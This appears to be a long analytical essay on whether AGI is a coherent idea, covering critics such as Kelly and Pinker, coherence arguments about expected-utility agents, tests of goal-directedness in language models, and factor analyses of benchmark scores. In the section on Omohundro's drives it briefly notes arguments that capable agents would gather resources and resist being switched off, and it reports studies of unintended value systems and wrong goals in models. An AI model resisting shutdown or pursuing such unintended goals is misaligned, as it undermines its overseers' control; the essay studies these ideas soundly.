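The best-known denials of AGI before it seemed close did not rely on theorems. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that minds combine many abilities in different proportions, so intelligence is not a single quantity, like loudness, that a machine could have more of than we do. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person could. He added that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist.

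Alison Gopnik finds the same kind of trade-off in children. She told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She thinks that no single type of intelligence can do everything, and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

AGI doesn't have to be the best at everything or have only one way of thinking, so these arguments don't rule it out, though they are good arguments against a machine that fits that description. An ordinary computer is slower at any given calculation than a chip designed for it, as Kelly would predict, but it can do accounts, edit films and play chess well enough to have replaced many specialised machines. With extra hardware, a computer could also run a fast learner and a steady planner side by side. Gopnik's point about different abilities counts against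 a single general ability behind human skills, but a machine could get its breadth from many parts, as with Thomson's bonds.

In 2022 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He was objecting to the idea of an all-purpose problem-solving power, not to psychologists' g, which he compared to horsepower, a useful number that summarises many features of an engine without explaining how cars move. He thought most descriptions of AGI were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, crediting a machine with the power to solve any problem.

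Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, an account of how an ideally intelligent system should act. Hutter had done so more than twenty years earlier with AIXI. Pinker could fairly reply that AIXI is close to the magic he was complaining about, since no computer can run it. But its definition is neither circular nor mystical, and AIXI is not clairvoyant, since it starts out ignorant and learns from experience.

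His own definition of intelligence, using information to attain a goal in an environment, is close to Legg and Hutter's. He inferred from it that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so we should expect only "better and better gadgets". The inference doesn't work, because one system can be good at pursuing many goals in many environments. A decathlon's ten events require different skills, and the winner would probably lose any one of them to a specialist, but we still say that some athletes are better all-rounders than others.

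The decathlon has the same weighting problem as AGI. Under the scoring tables used in 1984, Daley Thompson's and Jürgen Hingsen's best performances both scored 8,798 points. Under the tables that replaced them, Thompson's scores 8,847 and Hingsen's 8,832. The choice of tables affects how the two men rank against each other, but no sensible table would rank either man below someone who could only throw the javelin.

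Pinker's prediction about gadgets is a claim about engineering, which evidence can test. He said that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show it off. People now use its successors for both. His point about goals holds up better. He argued that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and has to come from outside a system's intelligence. If so, knowing how many kinds of problem a machine can solve would not tell us what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

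## From 2008: Whether a generally capable system must be an agent

Pinker thought that a system's goals have to come from outside its intelligence. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goals and intelligence are harder to separate, because advanced AI systems of any design will tend to behave like the rational agents of economics. If he is right, a generally intelligent machine would have to be an agent, which the sceptical case usually assumes without saying so.

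### Omohundro's drives and the money pump

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described several tendencies he expected in advanced AI unless designers counteracted them. One is that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In his talk on the subject, published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program whose owner also wants it to play checkers. The program has to decide which game to play, so it needs some way of weighing one against the other.

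When outcomes are uncertain, the system multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the plan's expected utility. A plan with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it ranks above a plan certain to produce an outcome worth 4.

The usual reason for expecting capable systems to choose this way is that others could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose a program rents office space for a company. It prefers office A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 to swap for an office it prefers. It starts with office C and $10,000. A dealer offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and collects $100 each time. The program is back in office C with $9,700. After 33 rounds it has $100 left, although in every trade it preferred the office it got to the one it gave up.

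In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls the argument from such cases "surprisingly simple". Its premises are that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is open to a series of trades that leads to a sure loss, and that AGIs will avoid sure losses. The conclusion is that we should expect AGIs to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Defenders of these coherence arguments often add that such a machine would look goal-directed, gather resources and resist being switched off.

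### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that maximising expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If the creature gets a utility of 1 for doing whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, every twitch maximises its utility, but nobody would call it goal-directed or expect it to gather resources.

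The same reasoning can excuse the program that rents offices, because it might like changing offices. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the visit.

Grace replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas people want to know what is likely. She also argues that coherence depends on what goes on inside a system as well as on how it behaves. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

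In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, which costs $52 a year more than the original membership. Although an observer could invent a utility function for which this was ideal, the program is failing by its own standards if it is acting on preferences for a good membership and for saving money. It might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a better program might replace it. Grace thinks the correction would probably produce a more consistent version of the same preferences, not a desire for that exact series of purchases.

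Developers already apply this kind of pressure when they train a model on whether its code passes a test. A model that went round in circles would score badly, whatever utility function an observer could invent for it. This is a good reason to expect training to produce systems that pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train AI, not on a theorem about intelligence. Grace accepts that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years under it, and the pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

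### Thornley's egg and album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem supports the claim about sure losses. Defenders often cite one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
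- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Exploitation does not appear in the theorem. The office program loses money because its preferences are not transitive, but Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness safely.

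Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

An exploiter could try to use this gap by getting the owner of the egg and a dollar to swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. The owner can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. They never preferred the egg to the album, so the rule doesn't make them act against their preferences.

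Thornley's proof that this always works assumes that people know which trades are coming. Someone who swapped the egg and the dollar for the album might unexpectedly have to exchange the album for either the egg alone or nothing. Both are worse than what they gave up, so they can't follow the rule. Thornley would blame the loss on their ignorance rather than the gap. That is fair, but real systems often don't know which trades are coming, so gaps could still leave them worse off.

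The owner of the egg and the album is clearly an agent, since we can predict that they would rescue either one from a fire. An agent therefore doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and Shah's robot shows that a system can maximise it without being an agent in any useful sense. Coherence arguments may help predict how a system with goals will change as it becomes more capable, but they don't show that a capable system must have goals. Omohundro started with systems that already had them.

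### General ability without an agent

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could be generally capable without being a single agent. He called the idea comprehensive AI services. One system might translate documents, another design computer chips and a third check the designs. Others would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do almost any work, including research on AI itself, although each would have a limited task and none would pursue long-term goals of its own.

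But someone has to combine the services. A company that wants to run a factory for a year could have its staff choose every step or give that job to another system. This system would pick actions to reach a goal, and would often be quicker than the staff. Customers may therefore want agents even if general ability doesn't require them.

In a 2022 essay, a writer known as Janus offered another non-agent picture, describing language models as simulators. A model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous range of writing, so it must be able to continue a doctor's notes, a swindler's letter or an argument between two characters. Janus thought that the characters could have goals while the model had none, much as the laws of physics have no goals although the people subject to them do. If so, a user who attributes a character's goals to the model is mistaken.

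The mistake is less clear once developers train a model to play one helpful character and to succeed at the tasks users give it. If the character reliably pursues those tasks, assuming it has goals helps predict what the whole system will do. The system is then an agent in the sense used here, at least while it plays that character.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, a higher standard that arguably only living things meet at present. They cite critics who say that language models have no goals apart from their prompts. They also argue that talk of beliefs and plans adds nothing to a mathematical description of what the models compute.

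Describing a system as having plans can make its behaviour much easier to predict, as it did for the chess player in the Game of Life, even though it doesn't describe the mechanism more precisely. A goal can also guide behaviour when it comes from a prompt, just as an employee who books a venue at the boss's request is still pursuing a goal.

Part of this dispute is about what "agent" means. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition".

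By 2026, companies were selling language models as agents, and customers were using them for long tasks such as repairing large programs. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes agents for cosmology research that combine a language model with tools and information about the task. The system receives a goal and chooses a sequence of actions. The ideal system would maximise the expected utility of the whole investigation.

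These uses make it hard to argue that language models can only be passive tools. But a company can call any product an agent, and a formula for an ideal agent doesn't measure how closely a real system resembles one. To find out, we need to test whether we can predict the system's behavior better by assuming it has goals.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Suppose we watch a robot cross a building and pass ten junctions, each with three exits. It may be an agent heading for its charger, in which case it takes the best exit 90% of the time, or a device that turns right, in which case it takes the right-hand exit 90% of the time. In both cases, it takes each of the other two exits 5% of the time.

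1. At six junctions, the right-hand exit is also the best, and the robot takes it. Both hypotheses gave this a 90% chance, so we learn nothing about which is true.
2. At three junctions, the robot takes the best exit, which isn't on the right. Each of these choices is 0.9/0.05, or 18, times as likely if it is an agent.
3. At the last junction, it turns right although another exit is better. This is 18 times as likely if it is a device.
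4. Overall, its behaviour is (18 × 18 × 18)/18, or 324, times as likely if it is an agent.

Someone who started 50% sure that the robot was an agent should now be 99.7% sure, and someone who started at 20% should be 98.8% sure. If the right-hand exit had been the best at all ten junctions, the robot would have looked just as purposeful on its way to the charger, but both people should have kept their original estimates.

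In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) applied this kind of comparison to a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled an agent as something that tries to reach a balloon but sometimes makes mistakes. Their devices react only to the triangle's last move and to what is directly in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices, even before allowing for errors.

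| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | About 12 |

The 66-step path was clumsy, but no simple reaction to the surroundings explained it well. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with one fixed goal. Treating it as an agent that could change its goal explained the path far better than either.

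This method also helps with Shah's objection. To treat the twitching robot as an agent, an observer has to include every twitch in the description of its goal. Orseau and colleagues propose a more general version that gives longer descriptions a lower starting probability, so the probability of such a goal would start near zero. As with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the length of a description depends on the language used, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their test gives a probability relative to an observer. Two reasonable observers could disagree about a borderline case, but they would disagree about the triangle that ran in circles only if one of them used a strange language.

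### Changing what actions do

Observation alone may not distinguish an agent from a device, since the two can behave alike for a long time. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that suggests an experiment. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

For example, we could move the robot's charger, or rewire its wheels so that the command to turn left makes it turn right. If the robot still reaches the charger, the outcome must have been guiding it. If it repeats the same commands and drives into a wall, its earlier trips to the charger wrongly suggested that the outcome was guiding it.

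The result depends on what the system is allowed to learn. If someone changed the rules of chess so that the first player to lose a queen won, Deep Blue would not notice by itself. But if a programmer entered the new rule, the program would use the same search to start giving its queen away. A system can also fail to adapt because it lacks the information or the skill, so a fair tester has to make sure it could have succeeded.

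### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose worse moves on grids that were larger or had more walls, perhaps only because these were harder. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. A fixed habit, such as preferring to go right, would have helped on some of these grids and hurt on others.

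They then blocked the way to the goal with a locked door. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

So the goal predicts most of what the model does, and a habit of going towards keys predicts many of its mistakes. Perhaps the model learned this habit from the many games and stories where keys are valuable. A useful account of the model would include both the goal and the habit.

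Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs could recover a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. These results give evidence about how the model pursues the goal, which its score alone could not.

### Consistent preferences

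Reaching a square on request doesn't show that a model has goals of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair more than once, in both orders.

They then fitted a model of choice that goes back to Thurstone, in which each outcome has an average utility and some random variation. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and their variances add up to 1, the one with the higher average should be chosen 84% of the time. Thurstone's model described the choices of more capable language models better. In the largest language models, fewer than 1% of trios of outcomes formed a cycle like the one that cost the office program its money, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would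 produce.

Developers presumably didn't intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

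More recent models may be consistent for a simpler reason. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that as models' choices about gambles became more stable, they also became more neutral towards risk. The paper suggests that the models increasingly calculate expected utility, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If so, their stability shows only that they can do the calculation, not that they care about the result.

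Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well models work. They measured the preferences of seven models about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used for fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

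| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry Zhou and Ackerman looked at | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or none | Plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Asking the models for more effort improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also responded to at least some consequences, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

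The models worked no better for an outcome they preferred than when no outcome was at stake. This weakens the objection that a person who would rather save elephants than rhinos might write equally good essays for either charity, since both causes are worthwhile. In these writing tasks, then, the preferences look like stable answers to questions about outcomes, not goals that the models work towards. The preferences could still affect other behaviour, such as which charity a model recommends.

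### Systematic and random errors

If a capable AI system pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this happens by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 14, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its squared error is 16. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and average squared error are both 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

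They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain it.

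As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the random part, as expected. Hägele and colleagues point out that a system acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements give this prediction only limited support. Error-incoherence is the share of error that is random, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 20, the random share rises from 50% to 67%, even though both kinds of error fell. The tasks also had clear right answers and, as they acknowledge, no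 serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. Such a mismatch is an obvious way for a system to acquire a wrong goal.

Random mistakes don't show that a system has no goal either, since a clumsy chess player makes them while trying to win. To know whether the system has a goal, we also have to look at what it does when things go well.

### When an attribution of agency is an illusion

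To say that a system has a goal is to predict what it will do when circumstances change. The attribution is an illusion if a simpler rule without the goal predicts the system's behaviour at least as well, including in new situations where the rule and the goal lead to different actions. It is also an illusion if the system keeps doing the same thing after its actions stop leading to the supposed goal, even though it has the information and skill to adjust.

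The claim that GPT-OSS-20B tries to reach the goal square passes this test. The claim that a model wants to save people of one nationality more than people of another passes when the model chooses between outcomes, but it failed when Zhou and Ackerman offered those outcomes as a reward for good writing.

There is therefore better evidence that models take goals from instructions than that they bring lasting goals to every task. To test for a lasting goal, researchers could give a model many unrelated jobs, each with a small opportunity to advance the same outcome, and then change which action advances it. If the instructions for each job still predicted the model's choices as well as the supposed goal did, the lasting agent would be an illusion. The model could still be an agent within each job and good at all of them.

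## From 2023: Testing language models for a general factor

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how many jobs a language model is good at. Since 2023, several research groups have treated models as test-takers and benchmarks as mental tests, and have looked for a general factor in the scores, as Spearman did in schoolboys' marks. Most have found one, and it accounts for more of the variance than g does in people.

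### Four samples of models

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway (who co-developed process overlap theory) and two colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks, grouped into four broad abilities. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the factors in advance and check how well they fit the data. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They suggested calling it "artificial general achievement", because the benchmarks seemed to measure what models had learned and gave little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

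Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They kept a factor only if it was stronger than the factors that turn up in random data. Only one factor passed, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

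*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), writing short programs (HumanEval) and PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first principal component of these scores explained 90% of the variance.

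| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | First component, 90% |

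The percentages aren't directly comparable, because principal component analysis gives a somewhat higher figure than factor analysis for the same scores, and a wider range of ability in the sample also raises the figure. The three factors found in 2023 don't necessarily contradict the later results, since correlated factors can share a higher-order general factor, as Thurstone's did.

### Why a strong factor is not breadth

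Krakauer argues that the claim that models are approaching AGI should mean that a single component of these correlations accounts for more and more of their performance across tasks. Some invented scores show why this is a mistake.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| E | 97 | 98 | 99 |
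| F | 98 | 99 | 97 |

One factor accounts for all of the variance among A, B and C, though none of them can do much. D, E and F can each do nearly everything, but every correlation across the three is −0.5 and there is no general factor. A general factor describes only how test-takers differ, so finding one is not evidence that AGI is near, and a machine could be an AGI even if there were no general factor.

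### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer also split the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. Krakauer's explanation is that at first every company trained larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some companies built models that reason at length before answering, and some concentrated on programming or tool use.

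This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. The first period has three models and the last has four. The two middle periods have seven each, and their shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.9 and 0.71. A single correlation of 0.71 among seven models is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.95. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink, which can weaken correlations just as a narrow range of ability did in Guilford's university students.

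Krakauer then removed the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the arithmetic produces this result whether or not there are any trade-offs. If we subtract a pupil's average mark from each of their marks, the results add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in one subject has to be below it in another. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −1/4.

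He calls a rotation of the factor his most consequential result. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotated the weights of the five benchmarks in the first component by 6.4 degrees. That is a small change, since a rotation of 90 degrees would mean that the old and new weights had nothing in common. It also depends on one model.

### Causes other than a general ability

Models' scores could correlate because newer models are better at almost everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Krakauer tested this by subtracting the score that each model's release date predicted. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so the release date explains only part of the factor.

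Two models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network. Developers usually train larger models with more data and more computing power, and all three tend to raise scores on all kinds of tests. Suppose programming and history scores each correlate at 0.9 with size and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, by the same rule as tests that load on g. If the actual correlation is 0.90, size doesn't fully explain it, and among models of equal size the two scores will correlate at (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47.

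Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds size into the factor model itself. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that ordinary factor models ignore size, so the ability they find is often a stand-in for it. The formulas that computer scientists use to predict scores from size have the opposite fault, because they ignore measurement error. Kearns's model combines the two in a chain:

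1. A model's size influences its capabilities.
2. Its capabilities influence its benchmark scores.
3. Each score also contains some error.

Kearns fitted this to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the fit improved on measures that penalise complicated models. The estimated capabilities also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method did.

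This is good evidence against treating the dominant factor as an ability in its own right. It doesn't settle whether increasing a model's size improves one general ability or many separate ones that grow together. Developers can test this more easily than psychologists can, because they could train two models of the same size, give one extra mathematics, and see whether it also gets better at law and history.

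Shared training data could link abilities too. Most companies train on overlapping collections of internet text. A company that gathers more of it, or cleans it better, gets a model that is better at chemistry, law and programming, even if nothing inside the model connects them.

Test questions sometimes leak into that text, and a model can then memorise the answers. A developer who lets one benchmark leak may well let others leak, which would raise several scores together. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted scores.

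The benchmarks may also overlap. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, as Spearman's tests of Latin grammar and Latin translation largely did.

Finally, a large sample may contain many near-copies of a few models, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit it to a leaderboard. Suppose 200 models were all slight variations on either model X or model Y. With three benchmarks, one of the two would lead on all of them a quarter of the time by luck alone. The correlations between benchmarks would then be close to 1, and a researcher who treated the 200 models as independent would be far too confident in those correlations.

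Whatever causes the factor, someone who knows a model's scores on four of Krakauer's benchmarks can predict its score on the fifth fairly well. But such predictions may fail for tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to breadth, defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify those abilities. The theory summarises about a century of factor analyses of human tests as a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory, is one of the paper's more than thirty authors.

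This definition uses the middle and bottom levels of the hierarchy and doesn't need g, the general factor at the top. A machine qualifies if it has all the abilities, whether or not a single factor connects them, so the arguments against g don't count against this definition.

The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
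| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 58 points in the first version of the paper. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the scores don't cover the much stronger ones released since.

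GPT-5 scores zero on storing new memories, such as remembering the gist of a story or consistently applying a user's correction in later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia. They say that developers hide it by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once, and hide unreliable recall by giving models search engines. In their view, these workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability".

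That charge of illusion is more precise than most, but it depends on what counts as part of the machine. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in the standard set-up, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. We could say the second set-up hid a weakness, or gave the model the equivalent of a notebook. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write.

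The choice and weighting of abilities also affect the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list of 16 broad abilities. That list includes smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, and treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we merge those two abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' list and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61%.

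### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Suppose a machine scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0)/10, or 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. If the pass mark for AGI is 80%, the machine is an AGI by the arithmetic mean but has no general intelligence by the geometric mean.

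Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for a missing ability. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

The s's are the scores, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The machine with one missing ability scores about a third. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

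The measure exposes weaknesses that a total score hides, but it is very sensitive to how a researcher treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive score, equivalent to 0.0001%, so that the formula still works.

| Score used in place of the zero | Geometric mean of the ten abilities |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 23% |
| 1% | 57% |

No test of memory could distinguish 0.0001% from 0, yet the choice between them moves the result by 23 points. Fourati also argues that 24% is a more realistic score for GPT-5 than 58% because it is closer to the model's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers can raise or lower scores by changing the difficulty of the questions.

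A better way to choose the rule is to ask what the tasks require. Suppose each task needs some number of the ten abilities, chosen at random, and the machine succeeds at a task only if all the abilities it needs work. Nine of the machine's abilities each work 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the tenth never works.

| Abilities needed per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
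| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is right for tasks that need one ability each, and zero is right for tasks that need them all. Most real work is probably in between. Researchers could study which abilities various jobs need and base the averaging rule on that evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reserving the name AGI for a score of 100%. Every averaging rule gives 100% when all the abilities are at 100%, and only then, so the choice of rule affects only how close a machine seems to be to AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

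The rule also matters less when no score is near zero. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, computer use and other work as 97.6%, 72.6%, 41.4%, 57.9% and 59.3%. Their arithmetic mean is 66%, their geometric mean 63% and their harmonic mean 61%. The benchmark with the lowest score may be harder for people too, so the spread from 41.4% to 97.6% doesn't by itself show an uneven profile.

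### Comparing machines with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes to deal with this by giving people the same tests as machines. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would compare a machine on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The machine would get a separate result for each faculty and no overall score. It might, for example, outperform 99% of the sample at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

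One of their milestones is to beat the median person on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 with one another, only one person in eleven would meet it. A machine that failed could therefore still be as broadly capable as a typical adult.

More fundamentally, a test may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. Repeating a list of digits is a good test of human working memory because people can hold only a few items in mind, but a language model can look back at the list. Before comparing groups of people, psychologists check that a test works the same way in each group, a condition called measurement invariance. We can't assume that it holds between people and language models.

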